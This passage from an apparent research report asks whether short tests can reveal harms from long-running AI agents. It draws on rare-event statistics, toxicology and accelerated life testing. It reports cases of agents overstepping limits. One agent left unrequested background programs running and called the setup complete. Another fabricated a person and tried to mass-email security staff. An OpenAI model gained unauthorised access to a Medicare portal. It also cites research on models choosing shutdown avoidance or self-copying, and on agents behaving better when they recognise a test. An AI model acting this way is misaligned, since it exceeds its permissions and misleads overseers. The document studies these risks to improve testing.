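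Some of the agents' actions had effects that could last much longer. When a researcher asked one agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. The computing time such programs use adds up until someone notices them, but a tester who listed the running programs would find them at once.

History mattered more in another case, in which an agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them used this mistake to pressure the agent, which deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. A fresh copy would not have had this mistake in its past, but a tester could create the same situation in an afternoon by giving it the post and the agent's notes.

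The presence of outsiders explains most of these failures better than how long the agents ran. Shapira and colleagues note that they let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the harness they used. People also started most of the agents' actions. The study was designed to show that serious failures exist, not to measure how often they occur, and it had no comparison group of agents that started fresh each day.

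### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a longer deployment with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. For about a month in 2025, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people restocked the fridge. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

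The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts, mistakes that could occur in a single conversation. Another failure took days to appear. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. In a one-day test, the agent would have appeared to have corrected its mistake.

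From 31 March to 1 April, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fools' Day.

Anthropic presents the episode as an illustration of how unpredictable models can be in long contexts, but does not know what triggered it. The setup was also misleading in places. For example, the agent had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack. A single episode is not enough to separate the effect of the long context from that of the misleading setup. There had also been some warning, because agents in Vending-Bench had collapsed in similarly odd ways.

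The shop continued for months, with newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London. Anthropic wrote in a second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer was among the most effective changes. Adding a second agent as its manager helped less. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

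Many of the remaining failures took only one conversation. For example, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents' overnight conversations more plausibly depended on how long the agents ran. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This probably requires hours without human interruption, though not months. Anthropic compares it to a tendency it had already described in the system card, or safety report, for Claude 4.

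The length of the deployment also made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, so no fixed version of the agent ran throughout. As people get used to a deployment, it can become a weaker test. Customers grew tired of asking for discounts, which improved the shop's results without making the agent any harder to persuade. When staff lost interest in trying to trick it, Anthropic brought in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to try.

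### A quick act with a late discovery

Detection was delayed in the Medicare portal case. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was looking for how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had difficulty finding the figures, according to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It then gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and examined internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

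The access happened at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the later dates, based on emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains access to the portal | 0 |
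| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

A longer test would not have helped, because the access took place during OpenAI's own training and evaluation. The company found the access only after an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led it to review billions of earlier runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had not detected it either. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If that is right,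 the missing safeguard was a check on what the model did while working towards its answer. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, recommends this kind of check in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

Late discovery can also leave the facts uncertain. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in its public statement later that month, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

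The case also gives reason for caution about OpenAI's report on its long-running model. On 20 July, the company wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model. By then, the Medicare access was a month old and OpenAI had not found it. A different model may have been responsible, but a company's failure to observe a problem is weak evidence that none occurred unless its monitoring would have revealed one.

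The attack on Hugging Face was also quick, lasting from 11 to 13 July according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. These cases show that agents can do serious things within hours or days, but they are weaker evidence that slow harms are rare. A break-in has a victim, a date and a log entry, so it is easier to recognise and report than a gradual decline in the quality of a company's records. We would therefore expect the best-known incidents to be quick even if slow harms were common.

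### Longer tests or more realistic ones

The deployments are better evidence for the argument's conclusion, that developers have to look for some harms after release, than for premise 2. Real use revealed failures that tests had missed, but most of those failures depended on a particular obstacle or a determined person, not on weeks of accumulated state. A developer who ran the same artificial test for three months could easily miss them again.

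None of these deployments could show how much the length of the run contributed to the agents' behaviour. Anthropic could have measured this by adapting the wiping experiment described earlier. It would have run two identical shops with the same customers and restored one agent's notes and files to their original state every night.

A long deployment can also reveal failures simply because more happens in it. Running the agent in 90 different offices for one day each might reveal more of these failures than running it in one office for 90 days, since the customers and obstacles would differ. But no one-day run would have shown the agent abolishing its discounts and then bringing them back.

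## What a short test sample can say about rare and cumulative harm

Even if a tester wakes fresh copies of the library agent 3,000 times and none of them does anything harmful, the chance of harm may still be well above zero. If the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the customer database at each wake-up, as in the earlier example, 74% of tests with 3,000 wake-ups would see no deletion.

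### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of harm in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be without making a clean result implausible. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

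p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 clean wake-ups, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per wake-up is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the library agent's real rate. If the real rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would have found a failure. The probability that this agent's rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

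Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If each lasts two minutes, 100 copies running at once could finish them in just over four days. But 300,000 longer episodes would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of a Zero Energy run with the newer model. A single failure would raise the number of episodes needed to about 474,000.

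The upper bound on the rate of harmful episodes assumes that the tester recognises every one. If the checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles. If the checks don't cover the nightly backup, no number of clean episodes limits the chance that the agent has switched it off.

### From episodes to hours

The same rule works for time if the hazard rate is constant. After H agent-hours without a harmful event, the upper bound on the hazard is 3/H per hour. The chance of harm in a run of T hours could then be as high as

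1 − exp(−3T/H)

| Agent-hours without harm | Upper bound on the hazard per hour | Upper bound on the chance of harm in a 720-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 2% |
| 215,000 | 0.000014 | 1% |

If an agent runs for 1,000 hours in testing without causing harm, its chance of causing harm in a month of continuous running could still be as high as 88% (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 months of testing without harm.

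If the hazard rises during a run, the bound applies only to run lengths that the tester has tried. A thousand clean one-hour runs limit the chance of harm in the first hour to about 0.3%, but they set no limit on the second hour. With the rising hazard used earlier, a developer who did 100,000 one-hour runs would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harm, and would then calculate that the risk in a 720-hour run was at most 2%, when the real risk is 87%. A million one-hour runs would produce about four failures on average, from which the developer would estimate the risk of the long run at only 0.3%.

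### Test cases that resemble one another

Testers often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. Those episodes are not fully independent, because an agent that copes with a scenario once will probably cope with it again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of episodes per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if the scenario makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if all episodes of a scenario end the same way. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 3,000 episodes give about as much information as 275 independent ones. The upper bound on the chance of harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90.

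To see why the loss is so large, suppose the agent is dangerous only in certain situations, such as when a download server is down, and does harm in 10% of the episodes there. A hundred episodes in one of these situations would almost certainly reveal the problem. A clean result therefore shows that none of the 30 scenarios was dangerous, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the situations in real use could still be. The agent could then do harm in up to about 1% of all episodes.

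Running the same scenarios more often hardly helps. With 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the test can never provide more information than 300 independent episodes would. If the tester spread the same 3,000 episodes over 300 scenarios, they would provide as much information as about 1,580 independent episodes.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every episode ended the same way. The estimate has to come from milder failures, which may cluster differently from severe ones. The design effect also describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when no failures have occurred.

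### Harm that never counts as a failure

A pass-or-fail count misses cumulative harm, however many episodes it covers. If 300,000 library upgrades all passed, the count would be the same whether the average slowdown was two milliseconds, as in the earlier example, or zero.

Measuring the slowdown takes far fewer upgrades. Some upgrades will make the site faster and others slower, so suppose their effects have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. After 400 upgrades, the standard error of the average is 20/√400, or one millisecond. If the measured average slowdown is two milliseconds, the 95% interval runs from about zero to four. Over 500 upgrades, that is anything from no slowdown to two extra seconds, which is imprecise but still a warning. After 10,000 upgrades, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4 milliseconds, or 0.8 to 1.2 seconds over 500 upgrades.

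The projection assumes that later upgrades resemble earlier ones, but early scores were a poor guide to later ones in the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues. The tester also has to choose what to measure. Recording 100 quantities, such as disk use and the number of permissions, makes the tester more likely to include the right one, but about five will appear to change by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

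### Older results from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

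Fixing bugs as they appear does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how one program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. To reach the required rate, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why continued testing has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining bugs are harder to find and each matters less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

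Few AI agents need to be as reliable as flight controls, and many can run through tests much faster than they work in deployment. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. The library agent is somewhat similar, since it works only two minutes in every hour. To show that the chance of some harm over 90 days is below 1%, a tester needs about 644,000 wake-ups without harm, which 100 copies could complete in nine days.

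This again assumes a constant failure rate. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli add that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing, because the tester would have to put it into a state typical of each point in its mission and measure the rate there. To do this for an agent, the tester would need to know what its files and notes look like in, say, week ten.

Developers of driverless cars face a similar problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take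 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

One reply is to count a more common event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, a million crash-free miles would be enough, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year. Kalra and Paddock likewise found that a few million miles without failure could show acceptable rates of crashes and injuries.

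Agent testers could similarly count attempts at harmful commands, including those that permissions block. But the count predicts harm only if attempts turn into harm about as often as they did before. An agent that makes half as many attempts could still be more dangerous if it is better at finding harmful commands that nothing blocks.

Developers can multiply an agent's failure rate by its monitor's only if the monitor is no more likely to fail on the episodes where the agent fails. In that case, if the agent does something harmful in one episode in 1,000 and the monitor misses one harmful episode in 1,000, harm gets through in one episode in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were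 independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. A monitor that uses the same model as the agent may well have the same blind spots, and showing that harm gets through in no more than one episode in a million would take about three million episodes of the two working together.

### What the tester already knew

The rule of three ignores everything except the test. In practice, a developer may have years of experience with earlier versions of an agent. Bayesian statistics can include that experience by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer believes about the hazard before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with a common form of prior, the chance of no harm in the next t hours is

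((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

Here t0 is the number of test hours without harm. The parameters a and b define the prior, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures in b hours.

Littlewood and Strigini derive t0/(t0 + t) for an observer with no prior knowledge, which is the formula with a = 1 and b = 0. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of getting through another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of harm in a 720-hour run is 42%. The rule of three gave 88% because it uses the highest risk plausibly consistent with the test, while 42% is an average over all possible hazard rates.

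If the previous version ran for 100,000 hours with one failure, and the developer expects the new version to be similar, then a = 1 and b = 100,000. The risk in a 720-hour run is about 0.7%, both before and after the 1,000-hour test, because nearly all the confidence comes from the old version's record. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ultra-reliable software, arguing that anyone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

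The argument then depends on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. A good record on earlier projects gives limited support. If a development method has succeeded five times out of five and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that it will succeed next time.

A short test can still catch a new version that is much worse from the start. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the hazard to 1 in 1,000 per hour. If 1,000 hours of testing pass without harm, the estimated risk in a 720-hour run falls from 5.8% to 2.7%. But if the higher hazard begins only after the first hour of a run, 1,000 one-hour tests without harm leave the estimate at 5.8%.

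### Extrapolating from close calls

A test that records only whether harm occurred misses how close the model came to causing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, used that information to forecast failures rarer than any in the test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. For example, if a model complies with a request once in 1,000 tries, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a test that tries the request once will almost always record a refusal.

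The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

ln S = αψ + β

S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fitted a line, with parameters α and β, to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extended the line to the point where S is 1/n.

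As a simplified example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On a line through these two points, −ln p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is then about 5% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from larger samples. In most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were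 within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often assistants given different instructions would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. The average error was five percentage points, or 14 when no instruction in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the bad option. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that the answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

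This is an exception to the rule of three, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, and that the line stays straight beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked it only on simulated deployments, at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

### When the worst cases are of a different kind

Later work has found conditions in which the forecast fails. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts labeled toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

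The forecast can be badly low if the test lacks a rare kind of input found in deployment. In a game where users tried to extract a password, 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the forecast line described only the ordinary prompts.

A random split between test and deployment queries can hide this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for a set of 7,725 queries, made up of 309 harmful requests worded 25 ways each. The queries were split randomly into test and deployment sets. If different wordings of the same request could land in different sets, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in other words. Forecasting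 results for new kinds of requests would be a harder test of the method.

The results also depend on who is using the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the rate varies substantially with the mix of prompts. A bound on that rate calculated from one customer's prompts may therefore be wrong for another's.

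Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecast, by training it so that the highest risk scores in a small test predict the highest in a larger deployment. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, the password game and a grid world with traps. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The largest models they trained had eight billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

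All these forecasts extrapolate to more queries, not to longer runs. A test made of one-hour runs contains none of the notes and files an agent has in week ten, which makes them much like the optimised attacks in the password game. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

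Testers could still learn more from a few long runs by estimating elicitation probabilities. Suppose a tester saves the library agent's complete state after ten weeks, and from that state the agent has a 1-in-500 chance of editing the payment system at its next wake-up. Continuing the run for one more wake-up would almost certainly not produce the edit. Restarting the agent from the saved state 1,500 times would have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and would take 50 agent-hours.

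## Acute and chronic toxicity testing as a comparison

Toxicologists have dealt with a version of premise 3 for decades, because a dose that is harmless once may do harm when taken every day for years. They test chemicals over several lengths of time, and have compared short and long tests often enough to give some guidance on when the long ones are worth running.

### How long toxicologists test

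The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes standard methods for testing chemicals. An acute test measures the effect of a single dose. In the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2008), a laboratory gives one rat a dose and usually waits 48 hours. If the rat survives, the next rat gets about three times as much, and if it dies, the next gets about a third as much. This gives an estimate of the LD50, the dose that would kill half the animals.

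In longer tests, animals receive the chemical every day. Staff weigh them and test their blood during the study, and later examine their organs. Dosing lasts 28 days in OECD's *Repeated Dose 28-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025). It lasts at least 90 days in what toxicologists call a subchronic test, described in OECD's *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025). Dosing normally lasts 12 months in OECD's *Chronic Toxicity Studies* (2018) and 24 months in the cancer phase of OECD's *Combined Chronic Toxicity/Carcinogenicity Studies*.

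| Test | Dosing | Observation | Rodents per dose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | Once | 14 days | One at a time | LD50 |
| 28-day | Daily for 28 days | 28 days | At least 10 | First signs of harm from repeated doses |
| Subchronic | Daily for at least 90 days | At least 90 days | At least 20 | Organs affected, possible build-up |
| Chronic | Daily for 12 months | 12 months | At least 40 | Cumulative harm |
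| Cancer | Daily for 24 months | 24 months | At least 100 | Tumours |

In the acute test, laboratories observe the animals for two weeks after a single dose because some effects are delayed. Even so, OECD warns that the method is impractical if deaths are likely five or more days after the dose. In the repeated-dose tests, laboratories can keep an extra group of animals alive after dosing stops to see whether the effects fade or persist.

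Twelve months is long enough for cumulative harm to appear in rats, but short enough that old age doesn't confuse the results. The right length depends on the animal. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's glossary entry *chronic toxicity test* defines such a test as one that covers most of the organism's lifespan.

Drug companies also have to test medicines on people. *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonises drug rules, covers medicines taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as the current version. About 1,500 people should take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than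 3%, by the rule of three. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in total because it required surveillance after approval.

ICH reasoned that most adverse events first occur within a few months, but was concerned that some serious ones might appear only after six months. It admits that it chose the figure of 100 people largely by judgement.

### Why a safe single dose says little about daily exposure

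A substance can build up in the body. Suppose someone takes a dose d every day, and the body clears a fixed share c of what it holds between doses. Just after the nth dose, the body holds

B(n) = (d/c)(1 − (1 − c)^n)

If the dose is 1 mg a day and the body clears half of the substance each day, the amount in the body never exceeds 2 mg. If the body clears only 1% a day, the amount reaches 25 mg after 28 days, 60 mg after 90 days and 97 mg after a year. If harm begins at 80 mg, a single dose of 79 mg is harmless, but 1 mg a day starts to do harm after about 160 days. A 90-day test at that daily dose would find nothing.

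A laboratory could still predict this harm from short tests. An acute test would show that harm begins at 80 mg, and a few weeks of measurements would show how slowly the body clears the substance. The laboratory could calculate the 160 days from these two results, so the harm is as predictable as the library agent's full disk.

Other slow harms occur without the substance building up in the body. Alcohol leaves the blood within about a day, but years of heavy drinking can scar the liver because the body doesn't fully repair the damage between drinks. Someone who measured only blood alcohol would miss the damage. Harm can also be latent, as when a single large dose of radiation causes cancer decades later. To predict this, a short test would have to recognise early damage to cells as a warning.

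### Haber's rule

Fritz Haber, a German chemist who worked on poison gas in the First World War, gave his name to a simple rule for trading concentration against time:

C × t = k

Here C is the concentration of the gas, t is how long someone breathes it, and k is a constant for a given degree of harm. If 100 parts per million (ppm) are dangerous for ten minutes, k is 1,000, so 10 ppm should be equally dangerous for 100 minutes.

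The rule works best over short periods, for substances whose damage adds up with little repair. It also predicts the same harm from 0.01 ppm over 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. That prediction is wrong if the body can clear so little gas as fast as it comes in, or if the gas does no damage below some threshold. For many gases, a high concentration does more harm than the rule predicts, so toxicologists use C^n × t = k instead, with n above 1. If n is 2 in the example, 10 ppm takes 1,000 minutes to do the same harm instead of 100.

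Testers who add up agent-hours rely on the same kind of assumption as Haber's rule, with the number of copies, N, in place of the concentration. The assumption holds if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull hazard of shape k, N × T^k has to stay the same instead, where T is the length of each run in hours. For the rising hazard used earlier, where k is 2, a thousand one-hour runs are equivalent to only one run of about 32 hours.

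### From short tests to long-term limits

Toxicologists who have only acute data sometimes use an acute-to-chronic ratio to estimate chronic toxicity, mostly for fish and other water animals. Suppose a chemical kills half the fish within days at 10 mg per litre, and the highest concentration that does no harm in a long study is 0.5 mg per litre, giving a ratio of 20. If a related chemical kills half the fish at 4 mg per litre, its safe long-term concentration might be about 0.2 mg per litre. This works only if both chemicals cause slow damage in similar ways, and the ratios can vary greatly between chemicals.

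Ratios like this would be risky for agents too. In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 had lost about six times as much content after 20 edits as after two, while Kimi K2.5 had lost about four times as much. Using GPT-5's ratio to predict Kimi K2.5's loss after 20 edits would have given 54%, but the actual loss was 36%.

When a repeated-dose study exists, regulators usually start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the study found no harmful effect. If rats show liver damage at 30 mg per kilogram of body weight but none at 10, the NOAEL is 10, although damage could begin anywhere between the two. The NOAEL also depends on the number of animals. If a dose harms 14% of rats, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 20 rats in a group would show the effect.

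To set a limit for people, regulators divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, usually ten for the difference between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. *A Comparison of the Results of Studies on Pesticides* (Baetcke, Phang and Dellarco, 2005) describes a further factor of three that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would apply if a chronic study were missing. For the insecticide cypermethrin, a one-year dog study gave a NOAEL of 6 mg per kilogram a day, which was divided by 100 to give a limit of 0.06. Without that study, the agency would have divided the NOAEL of 5 from a 90-day rat study by 300, giving a limit of about 0.017. The manufacturer would have saved the cost of the longer study but faced a much stricter limit.

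### When a longer test adds little

Baetcke and colleagues at the EPA examined whether a 13-week dog study could replace one lasting a year or more. They looked at 77 pesticides whose long-term limits came from dog studies. For 58, the shorter and longer studies gave similar results. For the other 19, harm seemed to begin at a lower dose in the longer study, but in 11 cases this was probably because the two studies had used different doses. The reviewers set aside five more for other reasons, such as insensitive measurements, leaving only three pesticides for which the longer study seemed to matter.

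No 13-week study was available for 35 of the pesticides, so the reviewers relied mainly on early blood tests from the long studies, which weakens the comparison. But other reviews support the same conclusion. According to NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal testing, one analysis found that leaving out the one-year dog study would have made no significant difference to safe exposure levels in 99% of the Japanese cases. Ono, Yoshizawa and Matsumoto (2018), in *Evaluation of Necessity of 1-year Toxicity Study in Dogs*, report that the study is no longer mandatory in the United States or the European Union. European scientists are now questioning the 90-day dog study as well. Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*, set out conditions under which regulators could waive it.

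The evidence on medicines is less favourable to short tests. Baetcke and colleagues cite a review of 27 drugs in which five of the one-year dog studies revealed something the six-month studies had not. An international working group later settled on nine-month studies for animals other than rodents. These results may be consistent with the pesticide reviews, because a long study can reveal a new kind of harm without changing the dose that regulators consider safe.

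The pesticide reviews do not show that three months of testing is generally enough, because the EPA also required a two-year study in rats. The one-year dog study was a second long test on another species. The reviewers could judge the dog study's value only because companies had already run both short and long studies on many pesticides. Nobody has a comparable set of paired results for agents, so developers would have to run some long tests alongside the short ones before they could tell which long tests to drop.

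### The comparison applied to agents

In this comparison, the agent is the chemical and the company that uses it is the animal.

| In toxicology | Closest counterpart for an agent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | How much the agent does, and how much it can affect | Badly, because there is no common unit |
| Clearance | The share of errors, false notes and unneeded permissions that people or software remove each day | Well, but it varies between customers |
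| Threshold | A full disk, or a run that outgrows the model's context | Well, if the tester knows what to measure |
| Test species | A simulated company that stands in for a real one | Partly, because the real one may react differently |
| Duration | Hours of running, steps or calendar days | Partly, because the right measure depends on the harm |

Clearance is the most useful of these. The formula for the amount of a substance in the body also works for errors that don't cause further errors, with new errors as the dose and the correction rate as the clearance. A tester could plant errors in a company's records and measure how quickly staff remove them. Errors may last longer in the agent's own files. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, the largest share of risky edits were to the agents' memory files, where they could remain until someone checked.

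Dose is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to agents. Toxicologists often give animals far more of a chemical than people will encounter, so that harm appears sooner and can be detected with fewer animals. It's unclear what a double dose of the library agent would be. A tester could wake it twice as often, install a second copy or give it wider permissions. Waking it more often would fill the disk sooner, while wider permissions would make each mistake more serious. If the tester made it propose ten times as many changes, the engineers might stop reading them, and the test would then measure a harm that wouldn't occur at the normal rate.

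A chemical also stays the same during a study, but an agent's notes change as it works, so in some ways it resembles both the chemical and the animal. Its developer may replace the model before a 12-month test is over. Unlike a rat's liver, which responds the same way whether or not anyone is watching, an agent may recognise a test and behave better than it would at work. A long test gives it more time to notice that the customers are simulated.

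In other respects, agents are much easier to test than animals. Laboratories have to assign rats to groups at random because no two are identical, but a tester can copy an agent with all its files on day 30 and continue one copy with its notes and another without them. If something goes wrong on day 60, the tester can restore the agent from day 59 and run it again. Tests can also be shortened by skipping the hours when an agent does nothing, whereas toxicologists who want quicker lifetime studies have to choose animals with short lives, which is partly why they like rats.

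### Test lengths tied to intended use

The comparison supports tiered test lengths based on how long customers will use the agent. The tiers described here are illustrative, not an established standard.

An agent that is wiped after every task would mostly need short tests, each with a follow-up period like the one after a single dose of a chemical. After a one-hour episode, the tester could keep the simulated company running for two weeks, break its main disk and see whether the backup works. An agent that keeps its notes for a month would need runs of at least a month. One that works indefinitely might need runs of 90 days or more, lasting until measures such as the number of errors and permissions stop changing.

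Toxicologists run the short tests first, and a sensible scheme for testing agents would do the same. Many failures can be found with only a slightly longer test. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that open models gave safe answers 85–100% of the time in the first turn, but that continued pressure exposed failures that single-turn tests had missed. Testers should look for such failures before starting a month-long run.

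The results of the short tests should also affect how long the next ones run. ICH asks for larger or longer trials if animal studies or related drugs suggest that harm may appear late. For an agent, the warning might be a notes file that keeps growing, or an earlier version that failed in its second month.

The long runs don't have to take more operating time than the short ones they replace. If 300 library agents each worked for 90 days without doing harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of harm in such a deployment. Those runs would take 648,000 wake-ups, almost the same as the 644,000 separate wake-ups calculated earlier, but the bound wouldn't assume a constant hazard. The simulated companies would have to differ as much as real customers do. With 100 runs, ICH's number, the bound would be 3%.

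Developers who can't wait for the long test could apply a version of the EPA's extra uncertainty factor. They might release an agent that has passed only a one-week test, but have the harness restore its notes and permissions to a checked state every week until the long test's results are available.

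## Making a short test stand in for long use

Premise 4 is that no substitute available before release closes the gap between short tests and long use. Engineers routinely use such substitutes because they can't test most products for as long as the products have to last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) notes that a satellite may have to work for 10 or 15 years, but its makers may have only eight months to test its components.

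### Accelerated life tests

The simplest way to shorten a test is to use the product more often. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week should last about ten months at 112 loads a week. This works only if each extra load does the same damage as an ordinary one. A toaster, for example, has to cool between uses, because built-up heat may change how many uses it survives.

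Engineers can also make a product age faster, usually by heating it. For a simple chemical reaction, the Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

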